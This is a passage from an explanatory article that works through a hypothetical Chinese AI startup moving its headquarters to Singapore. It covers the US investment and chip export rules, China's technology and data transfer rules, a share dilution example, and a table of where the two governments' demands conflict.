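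If the company stays in Beijing, the California fund can't invest because the model is above the Treasury's threshold. BIS might allow the company to buy some H200s, but not Blackwell chips, and Beijing discourages H200 purchases. The founders decide to move the headquarters to Singapore.

They first check the catalogue. The model is below China's draft thresholds for computing and size, but it could still fall under its catalogue entries for leading models, important data or capable agents. If it does, they must register before transferring the weights, and may need a license once the revision takes effect. Moving all the users' records would require a data security assessment, so they leave the records in China. They also need advice on the outbound investment rules before moving their shares or sending engineers.

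Once a startup's founders actually run it from Singapore, its chip suppliers still need a license, but their applications shouldn't face the presumption of denial that applies to Chinese groups. The startup could also rent chips without that computing power counting toward the limit for Chinese companies.

The California fund still can't invest, since Chinese citizens own 70 percent. Suppose a Japanese investor buys new shares equal to 30 percent of the enlarged company:

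70% × (100% − 30%) = 49%

The founders now hold less than half of the company. They must also give up any special voting rights or board majority that would keep them at half or more, and make sure that most of the company's spending doesn't go through Beijing.

The two governments' demands conflict here. The founders have to give up control to satisfy the US Treasury, but transferring control to foreigners can trigger registration and security review in China. Closing the Beijing office would help with American investors, but after the Manus case, Chinese officials could see it as an attempt to escape their rules.

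| Step | What the United States requires | What China requires | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the headquarters | Real management outside China | Permission to move restricted technology, and outbound investment procedures | Making the move genuine takes more staff and know-how out of China |
| Raising US money | Chinese citizens below 50%, and limited business in China | Possible clearance for US money, and review if foreigners gain control | Lower Chinese ownership helps with one government and hurts with the other |
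| Getting chips | A license for Singapore, and information about owners and use | Under the August draft, reports of foreign demands that threaten China's interests | A supplier's questions may have to go to Beijing |
| Selling to an American company | Compliance with the investment rule | Security review, and permission for any technology export | China can block a sale that US law allows |

A clear record of who wrote which code, and where, would help with both governments, but it wouldn't guarantee approval of the sale. If the American company bought the startup anyway and China later ordered it to undo the deal, returning the technology might require a US export license, as Morrison Foerster points out. By then the product could contain the buyer's own controlled code.

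Founders who want an American buyer therefore have good reason to leave China before they build anything valuable. Engineers may likewise have to choose earlier in their careers whether to stay or go abroad, according to Bloomberg.
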